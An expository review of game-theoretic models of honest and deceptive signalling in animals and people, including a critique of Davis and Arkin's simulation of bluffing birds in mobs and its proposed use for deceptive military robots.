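Game theorists call it a hybrid equilibrium when weak signallers sometimes bluff and receivers sometimes disregard the signal, as in the testing example. *Between cheap and costly signals* (Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger, 2013) proposed this kind of equilibrium to explain how communication can be partly honest without signals costing much. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), the explanation also avoids the two problems seen earlier with honest begging, which is costly to both sides and hard to reach.

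In the begging game, the parent disregards some begging instead of testing it. Kane and Zollman set out three conditions for a hybrid equilibrium:

1. The parent wants to feed needy children but not healthy ones.
2. Begging costs too little to stop a healthy child from begging if begging always works.
3. A parent that knew nothing about its child would do best to keep the food.

Under these conditions, each side's best strategy keeps changing in response to the other's, as in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If children beg only when needy, parents do best to feed those that beg. Healthy children then do best to beg too. Once all children beg, begging no longer shows which of them are needy, and parents do best to keep the food. Begging now only leaves a child worse off, so children that beg only when needy lose less than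 those that always beg, and honesty spreads again.

Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack, in *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, give formulas for the mixture at which the two sides balance. In the symbols used earlier, with *m* as the share of children that are needy, the share of children that beg only when needy is

*λ* = [*d* − *k*(*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)] / [(1 − *m*)(*d* − *kb*)],

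and the share of parents that respond to begging is

*μ* = *c*/(*b* − *kd*).

With the same payoffs as before and a begging cost of 0.1 for every child, the equilibrium has 57% of children begging only when needy, 43% always begging, and parents responding to 40% of begging. Half of all begging is false. If the cost doubles to 0.2, parents respond to 80% of begging, but the mixture of children does not change, because *c* does not appear in the first formula. Similarly, the penalty for bluffing did not affect the share of bluffers in the testing example. Parents in the first example also stopped responding when the share of cheap beggars reached 43%, since both figures depend only on what the parent gains and loses and on how many children are needy.

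A hybrid equilibrium is not strictly an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In Kane and Zollman's model, suppose a population contains only the two signaller strategies and two receiver strategies that make up the equilibrium. After a disturbance, it circles the equilibrium instead of returning to it, with dishonesty and unresponsiveness rising and falling in turn. If a few individuals using other strategies appear, evolution removes them and the circling continues. Someone who studied such a population for a few generations might wrongly conclude that honesty was collapsing or that bluffing was dying out.

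Kane and Zollman tested how readily these equilibria evolve. They found that a partly honest state was easier to reach than a fully honest one, but this result compared two different sets of games: one in which begging reduced fitness enough to guarantee honesty and one in which it did not. For a fairer comparison, they gave children two signals, so that the same population could evolve either kind of communication. One signal reduced fitness so much that only a needy child would use it, and the other reduced it so little that a healthy child would use it too. They drew 1,000 random sets of payoffs and let populations evolve for 50,000 generations from many random starting mixtures. In the vast majority of games, more starting mixtures led to the hybrid equilibrium than to the honest one. The honest equilibrium did better only when both signals reduced fitness very little.

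The formula for *μ* implies that, in a hybrid equilibrium, the share of parents that respond approaches zero as the signal's cost, *c*, does. The equilibrium then becomes hard to distinguish from one in which parents never respond. Kane and Zollman found that populations rarely evolved partial communication when the cost was near zero, and were most likely to do so when it was low but not negligible.

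The comparison leaves out other explanations for honesty, such as penalties that fall only on cheats. It also assumes very large populations without mutation or chance, and signals that an individual either gives or doesn't. Little is known about whether hybrid equilibria exist when need and begging vary by degrees, although this may better describe a chick that can beg more or less loudly.

Harrington and colleagues began with populations in which 97% of individuals neither signalled nor gave, because signalling must once have been rare, and tried a million random sets of payoffs for each type of equilibrium. The honest equilibrium was the hardest to reach and the hybrid the next hardest, which supports Kane and Zollman's ranking but suggests that silence may often persist. In smaller simulated populations, the cycle between honest and deceptive signalling did not appear under typical conditions.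 This may be partly because the programs chose parents by holding small tournaments and breeding from the winners, a method that earlier work had shown cannot settle on a stable mixture of strategies. Many computer simulations of signalling use this method, although natural selection does not work that way.

Similar mixtures arise outside biology. Elliott Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* studies a game devised by the economist Michael Spence, in which workers acquire education to show employers that they are able. Fully honest equilibria were unlikely to emerge, but partly informative mixtures were important in how the population evolved. In *Communication without common interest*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020) had people play a signalling game in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, players communicated partially even though the signal cost too little to align their interests.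 The only comparison was with a condition in which interests already coincided. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* points out that the experiment therefore does not show whether the cost of the signal or a difference in trade-offs kept players partly honest.

No such experiment can show that hybrid equilibria exist in nature. A hybrid equilibrium can look like honest signalling in which a few healthy chicks beg and a few parents fail to respond by mistake. To tell the two apart, Bergstrom and colleagues suggest looking for variation both in how signallers signal and in how receivers respond.

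A signalling system with an honest equilibrium can also have dishonest ones, and a population may settle at one that is partly dishonest. Számadó and colleagues therefore call it a non sequitur to infer, as Grafen did, that all signals must be honest if honest equilibria exist.

### Simulated contests with free signals

Rivals, as well as predators, can test a signaller. In Enquist's model of two animals contesting a resource, signals are free, and only the danger of an attack stops a weak animal from signalling strength. Számadó showed in 2000 that honest and cheating weak animals can coexist in this game. The cheat signals strength, then waits for its opponent to flee if the opponent has signalled weakness. If the opponent has also signalled strength, the cheat flees.

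In 2009 Szalai and Számadó simulated populations of such animals, and a variety of honest and partly dishonest mixtures of strategies evolved. Helgesen and colleagues replied that these simulations left out most of the possible strategies and changed the payoffs. Stable cheating did not evolve in their own simulations. They also claimed that no working model of an ambiguous threat display existed.

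The two groups had made four different assumptions, and Számadó varied them in 2017 to find out which were responsible for the disagreement.

| Assumption | Szalai and Számadó | Helgesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies that can evolve | 8 | All 324 |
| Starting population | The same 8 strategies | A random mixture of all strategies |
| Payoff when two equally strong animals both flee | Half the resource, minus the cost of a fight | Half the resource |
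| Values of costs and benefits | More than 10,000 combinations | 12 combinations |

The number of strategies mattered least. Because each animal in Számadó's simulations was strong or weak for life, many of the 324 strategies produced the same behaviour, and he counted 36 distinct ones. Honest and cheating strategies evolved readily even when all 36 could appear by mutation, if the other assumptions stayed as they were in 2009.

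The payoffs mattered more. Helgesen's version made cheating rarer but never eliminated it, and its effect depended on the costs and benefits. Changing the payoffs made little difference where honest signalling had been the usual outcome, but mixtures with cheating almost disappeared in one region where they had almost always evolved.

The starting population and the range of costs and benefits had the greatest influence. Populations that began with a random mixture of strategies mostly evolved to ignore signals, which reduced honest signalling at least as much as cheating. With Helgesen's 12 combinations of costs and benefits, signalling rarely evolved, whatever the other assumptions were. Signalling disappeared almost completely only when Számadó changed all four assumptions. Stable cheating was most common with the 2009 payoffs and starting strategies, in certain parts of the 2009 range.

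Számadó argues that a random start is unrealistic, because signals usually evolve from behaviour that is already informative. For example, an animal has to get into position before it attacks, and a rival that notices this can respond even if no signal has evolved. This is a good reason to prefer his starting populations in models of fights, though it does not show that his eight strategies are the right ones.

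His results cannot show how often to expect cheating in nature. He took his 3,000 combinations of costs and benefits from six regions where signalling had evolved in the 2009 simulations, so his results overstate how often cheating would evolve across the whole range. Genes also determine whether an animal is weak in his simulations, so the number of weak animals evolves along with their behaviour. That would not happen in a flock whose weak birds are young or ill. His results do contradict Helgesen's stronger claim, since stable cheating evolved under both sets of payoffs and with every strategy available.

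### Dishonesty that dies out and dishonesty that everyone shares

Dishonesty does not last in every model. When caterpillars attack a tomato plant, neighbours connected to it by a network of root fungi produce more defensive enzymes. Some biologists interpret this as a warning from the plant under attack. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) models whether such warnings could evolve among plants that live in small patches and compete with their neighbours.

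Honest warnings did not evolve, because a plant that warned its neighbours used its own resources to help its competitors. Relatedness did not change this, because when seeds stay close to home, a plant's neighbours are more likely to be its relatives but also compete more closely with its other relatives, and the two effects cancel out. False alarms could spread for a while because they made competitors waste resources on defence, but neighbours then evolved to ignore alarms.

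The testing calculation may explain why dishonesty fails in the plant model. Receivers tolerate false signals only while enough signals are true, and these plants have no reason to keep giving true ones. Every alarm ends up false, so the share of false signals exceeds any limit receivers could tolerate. Strong birds in a mob, by contrast, benefit from signaling truthfully because they want the hawk to leave, and weak birds can exploit the hawk's response to the strong ones.

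Scott and colleagues do not treat their result as a general rule, noting that dishonest signals can be stable if they are rare. Their example is the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird that warns meerkats of real predators but sometimes gives a false alarm and steals the food the meerkats leave behind. They also found that honest warnings between plants can be stable if plants direct them to relatives. It is an open question whether a few false alarms could then persist among the true ones.

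*The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* describes the opposite exception, in which exaggeration persists although every male exaggerates. In its model, two males compete for a female by displaying from a distance, then making physical contact, then fighting. Either can give up before the contact or before the fight. In the dishonest version of the model, a male of body size *B* with a signal of size *S* appears to have a fighting ability of (1 + *S*)*B*, but his real ability is only *B*. Raised fur might have this effect.

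If every male has the same signal, exaggeration doesn't hide who is stronger. With *S* at 0.5, males of sizes 1 and 2 look like 1.5 and 3, so the larger still looks twice as strong. But a male with a smaller signal than the rest would look weaker than he is, so every male has to keep exaggerating. Signals also vary somewhat by chance. If *S* ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, a male of size 1.95 with a large signal looks slightly stronger than a male of size 2 with a small one. Such mistakes happen only between males of similar size, so appearance remains a useful guide to strength.

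Opponents in this model cannot tell how much of an animal's apparent strength comes from its real size and how much from its signal. If they ignored apparent strength, they would also lose information about real size. Bluffing can therefore persist without an honest minority or majority, because each signal is partly true. A weak bird that puffs itself up could benefit in the same way, but a bird either joins a mob or doesn't, so joining is a signal with no such true part.

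Physical contact works as a test in this model because it reveals a male's real fighting ability, though both males lose something by it. Dishonest signals grew largest when most contests ended before contact, which fits the idea that bluffing is most beneficial when testing is rare. As the penalty for losing a fight rose from a low level, males became less willing to make contact, and dishonest signals grew. Once the penalty was high enough, males often gave up after contact instead of fighting. This made contact a safer way to test an opponent, so males used it more and dishonest signals shrank. Harsher penalties reduce testing in the simple calculation with the hawk, but they can increase it when males can test an opponent without fighting him.

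Exaggeration persists in this model partly because of the model's assumptions. The signal can only be honest or dishonest, and males can evolve to be more or less aggressive in general but not to pay less attention to apparent strength. If they could, they would probably discount an unreliable signal, and might ignore an extremely unreliable one. But even weak information may be enough to keep receivers paying attention. Male Blanchard's cricket frogs, for example, judge rivals by the pitch of their calls, which is only weakly related to fighting ability.

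## The bird-mobbing simulation

In most of the models so far, one animal signals to one receiver, and the risk of bluffing depends on how that receiver responds. In a mob, the risk also depends on how many other birds have joined. A weak bird is safe in a mob large enough to drive the predator off, but in a mob one bird too small, the weak bird may be the easiest to catch. Davis and Arkin (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, simulated mobbing to find out when a weak bird should join.

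### Origins of the study

Davis and Arkin presented the eight-page paper in Brussels at ANTS 2012, a conference on swarm intelligence, which is the study of how groups of animals or machines coordinate without central control. Georgia Tech also published it as a technical report. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the work under the same grant that supported a study of wolf packs by Madden and Arkin. Both studies were part of Heterogeneous Unmanned Networked Teams (HUNT), a project that began in 2008 and used animal groups as models for teams made up of different kinds of robots.

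Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine's *Arkin Studies Animals to Build Smarter Robots* (2014) describes how the project came to study mobbing. Arkin's group began with birds whose males gather around an especially attractive male to meet females, which suggested a way to spread robots behind enemy lines without a fixed formation. They then turned to wolves, expecting to find coordinated hunting, but the ecologist Dan MacNulty told them that each wolf acts for itself. A wolf chasing an elk may show the others that the elk is weak, which could explain the pack's success. The group next studied mobbing and asked whether a weak animal should hide its weakness. For a robot, weakness might mean low power or no ammunition.

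Arabian babblers suited the question because they depend on mobbing. Biologists who advised the group had also pointed it to the handicap principle, and Arkin notes that mobbing was one of the principle's original case studies. Davis and Arkin thus looked for conditions in which dishonesty would be useful in a behaviour that had served as an example of honest signalling.

### How the model works

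The simulation has strong birds, which can usually escape an attack, and weak birds, which are usually caught. A weak bird that joins the mob is bluffing. Once the mob reaches a minimum size, its harassment frustrates the predator enough that it flees without attacking. If the mob is too small, the predator attacks, and the weak birds in the mob are in the most danger.

Davis and Arkin compared mortality in mobs of different sizes, with and without bluffers. Arkin's summary describes the results only in words and refers readers to the conference paper for the numbers. The summary and the paper's abstract show the direction of each effect but not its size. Neither gives the mortality rates, the mob sizes, the proportions of bluffers, the number of runs or the level of frustration at which the predator fled.

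According to the abstract, the simulation uses "Grafen's Dishonesty Model", presumably Johnstone and Grafen's 1993 model, which Arkin cites. That model is a begging game between one signaller and one donor, so the harm that begging does to the signaller does not depend on what other signallers do. In a mob, a bluffer suffers nothing if enough others join but may die if they don't. Arkin does not explain how he and Davis adapted the begging game to allow for this.

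This difference limits how far the earlier theory applies to the simulation. Bluffing would be stable as it is in the begging game only if the predator did better, on average, by leaving a mob of the minimum size than by attacking it. The simulated predator flees at a fixed level of frustration, whether or not leaving is the better choice. The simulation can therefore show how bluffing affects the birds while the predator behaves this way, but not why the predator would keep behaving that way.

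### The results

Bluffing is best when it brings the mob up to the minimum size, and complete honesty gives the lowest mortality in smaller mobs. These two main results follow almost directly from the assumptions. If a predator always retreats from a mob of six, then a weak bird that joins five strong ones saves the whole mob from attack. If the mob would still be too small with the weak bird in it, joining puts an easy victim within the predator's reach. The simulation shows the consequences of a threshold, but it is not independent evidence that real predators have one.

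Davis and Arkin found another exception. When they reduced the cost of bluffing, adding bluffers could lower mortality even if the predator attacked. Arkin does not say why. Perhaps a larger mob spreads the risk over more birds, but whether that would lower mortality depends on how the simulation measures it.

### Whose mortality?

Arkin's summary does not define "mortality rate". It could mean deaths per bird in the mob, deaths per bird in the whole flock, or the bluffer's own chance of dying. An invented example shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a flock has four strong birds and one weak one, and even all five mobbing together cannot drive a hawk away. The hawk strikes at one mobber, chosen at random. A strong bird dies in 10% of the strikes aimed at it, and a bird that hides is never killed. The table compares a dangerous bluff, in which the weak bird dies in 50%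 of the strikes aimed at it, with a safer one, in which it dies in 20%.

| Measure | Weak bird hides | Dangerous bluff | Safer bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per attack | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Deaths per bird in the mob | 2.5% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Deaths per bird in the flock | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Risk to each strong bird | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Risk to the weak bird | 0% | 10% | 4% |

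Deaths per bird in the mob follow the pattern Arkin reports. Honesty is better when bluffing is dangerous, and bluffing is slightly better when it is safer. Yet more birds die with the safer bluff than with no bluff, so mortality across the whole flock rises. The rate per mobbing bird falls only because the bluffer adds a bird to the mob, whereas the calculation leaves out a bird that hides.

The safer bluff could also save lives if hiding were dangerous. If a hidden bird had a 3% risk of dying, the flock would lose an average of 0.13 birds when the weak bird hid and 0.12 when it bluffed. The weak bird would still be worse off bluffing, because its risk would rise from 3% to 4%. If hiding carried a 5% risk, the weak bird would benefit too. Davis and Arkin's exception could therefore show a benefit to the bluffer, to the flock or to neither, depending on which birds they counted and what happened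 to those that stayed out of the mob.

The strong birds gain even from the dangerous bluff, because the bluffer takes a fifth of the hawk's strikes. If the hawk could pick out the weak bird, the strong birds would gain more and the weak one would lose more. Strong birds might therefore benefit from having a bluffer in a mob that has no chance of driving the hawk away.

### How the press described the findings

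According to Georgia Tech's December 2012 press release, the team investigated whether a simulated babbler is more likely to survive if it feigns strength. That question concerns the bluffer's own survival, whereas Arkin's summary gives results for the mob. The two measures agree when a bluff completes the mob, because every member then escapes attack. In smaller mobs they can differ, as they do for the strong and weak birds in the table.

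The press release also attributes to Arkin the claim that the reward for deceit by a few agents "sometimes outweighs the risk of being caught". This fits the results only loosely. When bluffers bring the mob up to the minimum size, they run no risk, because the predator always leaves. A weak bird would face a risk if it had to decide whether to join before knowing how many others would, but Arkin reports results for mobs of a given size. Bluffers do face a risk in the exception for bluffs that carry little penalty, but there the claim is true of them only if their own mortality fell.

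The number of bluffers needed depends on how far the strong birds fall short of the minimum, so the reported results don't show that "a few" is the right number. If the minimum is ten, nine strong birds need one bluffer and six need four. If only three bluffers joined the six, the group would still be too small and all three would face an attack.

Fox News reported that bluffing was the best approach provided there were enough robots to drive the predator away. This leaves out what the bluffers must contribute, since a bluffer adds nothing to the mob's success if the strong birds can already drive the predator off by themselves. Fox also describes a robot equipped with the bluff, while the press release describes a simulated babbler.

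### Does the bluff itself drive the predator away?

In Arkin's account, the predator leaves because harassment frustrates it, and a weak bird's calls and dives may frustrate it as much as a strong bird's. If so, the predator makes no mistake by leaving, because it does face that many noisy birds.

Davis and Arkin could have separated the effect of harassment from that of apparent strength by running the same mobs against a predator that knew which birds were weak. If it still fled at the same mob size, the additional harassment would explain the success. If it attacked the weak birds instead, the success would have depended on their appearing strong. Arkin mentions no such test in the summary. Without one, the finding that bluffing is best at the minimum mob size is stronger evidence for the value of weak birds joining than for the value of deception.

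### Fixed behaviour and single encounters

Arkin describes the effect of adding deceptive agents to a mob, but mentions no process by which the birds learn or successful strategies spread. On this description, the simulation compares mixtures of birds that the experimenters chose. It can identify the mixture with the lowest mortality, but a population would not necessarily evolve towards that mixture or stay there. An evolutionary version would have to include whatever made joining the mob worthwhile for a weak bird, which might be that hiding is dangerous or that its relatives are in the mob.

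Arkin's summary does not mention a predator that learns either. Suppose a hawk leaves any mob of six, but then happens to attack one and easily catches a weak bird. If it then takes seven birds to drive the hawk off, five strong birds and a bluffer no longer succeed. They are now one of the smaller mobs, in which honesty gives the lowest mortality. The best strategy can thus change from bluffing to honesty without any change in the flock.

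Arkin acknowledges that robot deception is in its infancy and needs considerable further study, particularly for situations that are not "simple one-shot deception scenarios". He argues that a robot would need a much more sophisticated model of its opponent to keep a deception going. His earlier work with Alan Wagner included a simple version of such a model. In a game of hide-and-seek, their robot assessed whether it was in conflict with its opponent, probed what the opponent could perceive and do, and chose an action that would mislead it. Arkin does not describe the mobbing birds as modelling the predator in this way.

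### From simulation to robots

The hide-and-seek work had succeeded both in simulation and on real robots by the time Arkin wrote his summary in 2012. For mobbing he had only simulation results, which he said his group was "in the process of importing" to robots. In a press release later that year, Georgia Tech mentioned a "simulation and demo" of mobbing but did not describe the demo. It also reported a result from another project, based on squirrels that visit empty food stores when a rival is watching. A robot that copied this behaviour lured a second robot to the wrong places and delayed its discovery of the real store.

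None of the accounts cited here reports that robots drove off an opponent by bluffing. The abstract for a 2013 talk by Arkin mentions "simulation and robotic results" from a list of animal models that includes mobbing, but does not specify which of them his group had tried on robots. According to the 2014 alumni magazine article, the wolf research succeeded both in simulation and on robots, while the mobbing research was only simulated. *Misdirection in Robot Teams* (Arkin, Pettinati and colleagues, 2021) lists the mobbing study among earlier research and does not mention a robot trial of it. By then the laboratory was studying how to mislead whole teams of robots. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, for example, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan used confederates that mixed with a rival team and drew it towards a chosen place. Arkin still included mobbing in his talks in 2024 as a case of feigned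 strength.

*Attraction, Deception, and Sacrifice*, which the American museum The Henry Ford put online in December 2025, is a reprint of a 2014 interview, not a more recent assessment. In it, Arkin mentions babbler mobbing only as one of several models for teams whose members differ, and gives no results. He says he plans to study when an agent should sacrifice its resources, or even its existence, for other members of its team. This question already arises in the mobbing study when a bluff protects the strong birds at the weak bird's expense.

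### Military use and ethics

The paper's abstract presents the results as a sign that the behaviour is valuable in military situations. In the press release, Arkin argues that a robot that is honest about its abilities risks capture or destruction, and that deception at the right time could reduce the threat. His example is a single threatened robot that cannot protect itself. But the simulation's strongest result depends on a group becoming large enough to drive the opponent away. A lone robot has no group to bring up to that size, so it is more like a weak bird in a mob that is too small, for which honesty was usually better. Honesty also differs between the two cases, because a weak bird can be honest by staying out of the mob, but a robot that an enemy has already found may have no such option.

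Arkin defends research on deception in war by citing Sun Tzu, Machiavelli and a US Army manual. He is more worried about the research ideas spreading beyond the military, which he warns would raise serious ethical concerns. In their 2021 presentation, Arkin and colleagues note that Kantian ethics treats lying as fundamentally wrong, while a utilitarian might accept a robot that deceives a panicking person to rescue them. They ask whether such cases justify giving robots the capacity to deceive at all, and leave the question open. They add that no ethical guidelines were in force for researchers in the field, and warn that people may eventually be unable to trust their own devices.

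## Why the value of a bluff depends on group size

Davis and Arkin reported mortality for mobs of a given size, but a weak bird often has to join or hide before it knows how many others will join. If it joins, it may be the last bird the mob needs to succeed, or it may be exposed in a mob that fails. Both chances change with the size of the flock, as the simple model below shows. The model uses invented numbers for illustration and is not a reconstruction of Davis and Arkin's simulation.

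### The weak bird's choice

Suppose that a mob of at least *T* birds always drives the hawk away and nobody dies. If fewer than *T* join, the hawk attacks, and a weak bird dies with probability *r* if it hid and *b* if it joined. Joining a failed mob is more dangerous than hiding, so *b* is greater than *r*. If *X* is the number of other birds that join, there are three possibilities:

- *X* is *T* or more. The mob succeeds without the weak bird, which is safe whether it joins or hides.
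- *X* is exactly *T* − 1. The weak bird is the decisive member, meaning that its joining takes the group from just below the threshold to the threshold. By joining, it escapes a risk of *r*.
- *X* is *T* − 2 or less. The mob fails even with the weak bird in it, so joining raises the bird's risk by *b* − *r*.

Joining therefore reduces the bird's risk of dying by

P(*X* = *T* − 1) × *r* − P(*X* ≤ *T* − 2) × (*b* − *r*).

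The first term is the chance that the weak bird's joining makes the mob succeed, multiplied by the risk the bird avoids when it does. The second is the chance that the mob fails even with the weak bird, multiplied by the extra danger of being in it. The case where the mob succeeds without the weak bird contributes nothing.

A weak bird should therefore consider only the occasions when the others would fall short on their own. Joining is worthwhile if the others are exactly one bird short on more than a fraction 1 − *r*/*b* of those occasions. When *r* is 0.10, that fraction is one third if *b* is 0.15 and two thirds if *b* is 0.30.

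If the bird knows that exactly *T* − 1 others have joined, it gains *r* by bluffing. If it knows that fewer have joined, it loses *b* − *r*. These two cases match Davis and Arkin's main findings, but the model does not reproduce their exception, in which bluffers lowered mortality even though the predator attacked. For the bluffer itself to benefit in that case, *b* would have to be lower than *r*.

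### An example with a threshold of six

Suppose *T* is 6, *r* is 0.10, and each of the other birds joins independently with probability 0.7. The last two columns of the table give the weak bird's gain from joining, in deaths avoided per 1,000 encounters.

| Other birds in the flock | Chance that exactly five join | Chance that four or fewer join | Gain if *b* = 0.15 | Gain if *b* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
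| 4 | 0% | 100% | −50 | −200 |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | −25 | −150 |
| 6 | 30% | 58% | 1 | −86 |
| 7 | 32% | 35% | 14 | −39 |
| 8 | 25% | 19% | 16 | −13 |
| 9 | 17% | 10% | 12 | −3 |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.9% | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With four others, the mob cannot reach six birds even if all of them join, so bluffing brings only danger. With five others, the weak bird makes the difference only if all of them join. At the lower value of *b*, its gain peaks with eight others, where joining reduces its risk of dying by almost 0.016. With 15 others, ten or eleven of them usually join, so the mob hardly ever needs one more bird to reach six.

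Doubling *b* moves the break-even point from six others to ten. At that size the bird is decisive in only one encounter in ten, so it gains little by joining. Even at the best flock size, with eleven others, joining reduces its risk by only 0.0013. A very vulnerable bird therefore has almost no reason of its own to bluff in a flock of any size.

Flock size matters here only because it changes how many others are likely to join. If each of 15 others joined with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, about six would join on average, and a bird with *b* at 0.15 would gain 8 per 1,000 instead of 0.3. The tiny gains in large flocks therefore depend on birds being as willing to join a large mob as a small one, which is doubtful if joining puts a bird at a disadvantage.

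### A small cost of joining

A weak bird that joins a mob uses energy and loses feeding time even if the mob succeeds, which the calculations so far have ignored. If this loss is as bad for the bird as an additional 0.005 risk of dying (5 per 1,000 encounters), joining is worthwhile only if there are between seven and ten others when *b* is 0.15, and never when *b* is 0.30.

If the cost is only 1 per 1,000, the range widens to between six and thirteen others. But any fixed cost eventually exceeds the gain as the flock grows, because the gain shrinks towards zero.

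A weak bird hides in a small flock because the mob will probably fail, and in a large flock because the mob will probably succeed without its help.

### When the flock gains and the bluffer loses

A decisive bird saves others as well as itself. Suppose that each of the other birds has a 5% risk of dying when the mob fails, regardless of whether it or the weak bird joined. With eight others, the weak bird is decisive in 25% of encounters and prevents an average of 0.4 deaths among them each time, which saves 102 lives per 1,000 encounters. With *b* at 0.30, the weak bird itself loses 13 lives per 1,000 encounters, so the flock's net gain is 88 (the figures are rounded separately).

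With five others or fewer, both the flock and the bluffer lose. With six to nine, the flock gains but the bluffer loses. The bluff is often decisive at these sizes, but it is still too dangerous for the bird that makes it. With ten or more, both gain, unless the weak bird loses more by joining than the small benefit it gets.

Kinship could resolve some of this conflict. If the others are full siblings, whose survival counts half as much to the weak bird as its own, it should join when there are seven, eight or nine of them. With six, its own loss of 86 exceeds half of the others' gain of 91. The survival of half-siblings counts a quarter as much as its own, which is enough with eight or nine others but not with seven.

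### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists and sociologists call a simpler version of this conflict the volunteer's dilemma. The earlier babbler case, in which one caller was enough to deter a raptor, is an example. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) connected the game to the "diffusion of responsibility" that Darley and Latané described in 1968, in which bystanders fail to help because each leaves it to the others.

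The game corresponds to *T* = 1 in the mob model. One volunteer is then enough to guarantee success, so no volunteer can end up in a failed effort, and the danger term disappears. The bird only weighs what it loses by calling against the chance that nobody else will call.

At the hiding rates given earlier for babblers, the chance that all of them hide rises from 1% in a pair to 5.6% in a group of five. It approaches 10% as the group grows, because calling harms a bird a tenth as much as it would be harmed if no bird called. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) shows the same pattern for people leaving a building who might stop to rescue an injured person. As the number of passers-by increases, each becomes less likely to help, and the chance of a rescue falls towards a fixed level above zero.

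Diekmann noted that players who randomise in this way do no better on average than they could guarantee by playing cautiously, which for the babblers means always calling. Each bird in the group of five loses the equivalent of one call on average, so the group loses the equivalent of five, when one agreed caller could have protected them all with a single call. Diekmann concluded that there is a definitive answer to what a rational player should do only in a version of the game with free communication.

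### When the group needs several volunteers

Mobbing usually takes more than one bird. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analyse a game that Palfrey and Rosenthal introduced in 1984, in which the effort succeeds if at least *k* of *n* players contribute. Everyone then receives a benefit of 1, and each contributor pays *c* whether or not the effort succeeds. A player is willing to randomise only if its chance of being decisive equals the cost:

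C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) = *c*,

where *p* is the probability that each player contributes and C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 contributors from the other *n* − 1 players.

This equation usually has two solutions or none. When there are two, only the one with more participation is stable. Nobody contributing is also always a stable equilibrium, because a lone contributor would give something up and gain nothing. Nöldeke and Peña proved that both the chance of success and each player's expected payoff fall as the group grows, even in the best equilibrium that identical players can reach without assigning roles. This supports Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

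One of their examples has a threshold of six and a cost of 0.2. Solving the equation for three group sizes gives the following figures for the best equilibrium.

| Players in the group | Each contributes with probability | Average number of contributors | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96% | 6.7 | 97% |
| 12 | 54% | 6.5 | 72% |
| 22 | 25% | 5.4 | 47% |
| 23 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The effort collapses altogether when the group grows from 22 to 23 players, because at 23 no level of participation makes a player decisive often enough to justify the cost. With a threshold of six, this collapse occurs only if the cost is above about 0.175. At a cost of 0.1, the chance of success levels off near 79% as the group grows.

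When the cost is low enough (below about 0.077 for a threshold of six), the average number of contributors eventually rises with group size, but the chance of success still falls. This is because the number who turn up becomes less predictable, and falling short by one bird is as bad as falling short by five.

In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013), as in Nöldeke and Peña's game, volunteers lose the same amount whether the group succeeds or fails. A weak bird that bluffs in the mob model mainly risks harm from a failed mob, and that risk disappears when success is certain. If joining has no other drawback, a flock in which every bird joins has no problem with free riders, because a bird gains nothing by hiding from a hawk that is about to leave. A fixed loss from joining would bring the volunteer's dilemma back. Even without one, it is difficult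 for a flock to get from no birds joining to all of them joining.

Nöldeke and Peña assume that all players are identical and know each other's costs. They note that in a 2002 model by Johnson, one volunteer is enough but players have private costs and benefits. In that model, larger groups did better on average, and their chance of success could rise or fall as group size increased. This may describe a mixed flock better, since a larger flock is likely to contain more strong birds that can mob at little risk. The proof that large groups do worse may therefore not apply to large flocks.

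### Do larger groups contribute less?

Experiments with people support only part of the theory. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), they show that individuals are less likely to volunteer in larger groups, but typically do not show that larger groups are less likely to get a volunteer. The effect on individuals is also inconsistent. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had people play the one-volunteer game once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Willingness to volunteer did not simply fall as group size increased, and a higher cost of volunteering discouraged people only in the smallest groups.

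One possible explanation is that people do not know how likely someone else is to volunteer, and dislike not knowing. Guha (2020) modelled such players in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*. In the model, the chance of getting a volunteer can fall as a small group grows, but in larger groups someone is certain to volunteer, because the players split into some who always do and others who never do. A flock might split the same way if its strong birds always mob, though for a different reason.

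The effect of group size also differs among other species. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* reports that individual bacteria whose toxin works only above a certain amount invested most in producing it in groups of intermediate size. This resembles the peak in the mob model, although the bacteria produced real toxin rather than feigning strength. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* reports more frequent cooperation in large groups, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson's argument.

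An experiment on pine sawfly larvae comes closer to bluffing. When threatened, the larvae rear up into a U shape, and many then release a sticky, resinous fluid that repels predators. For *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence* (2026), Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues removed the fluid from some larvae by pressing them repeatedly with a cotton swab. These larvae released less fluid afterwards but were about as likely as the others to rear up, so they were still giving the display with less fluid to back it up.

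Van Meyel and colleagues placed groups of 5 and 20 larvae near the trails of wood ants and counted the survivors after seven hours. For each group size, they used ten groups of larvae depleted of their defensive fluid and ten groups of undepleted larvae. Depletion reduced survival, especially in the small groups, as expected if each defender more often determines the outcome there. In groups of five, the posture did not adequately make up for the lost fluid. The experiment can't show whether the posture helped at all, because every group was able to display it.

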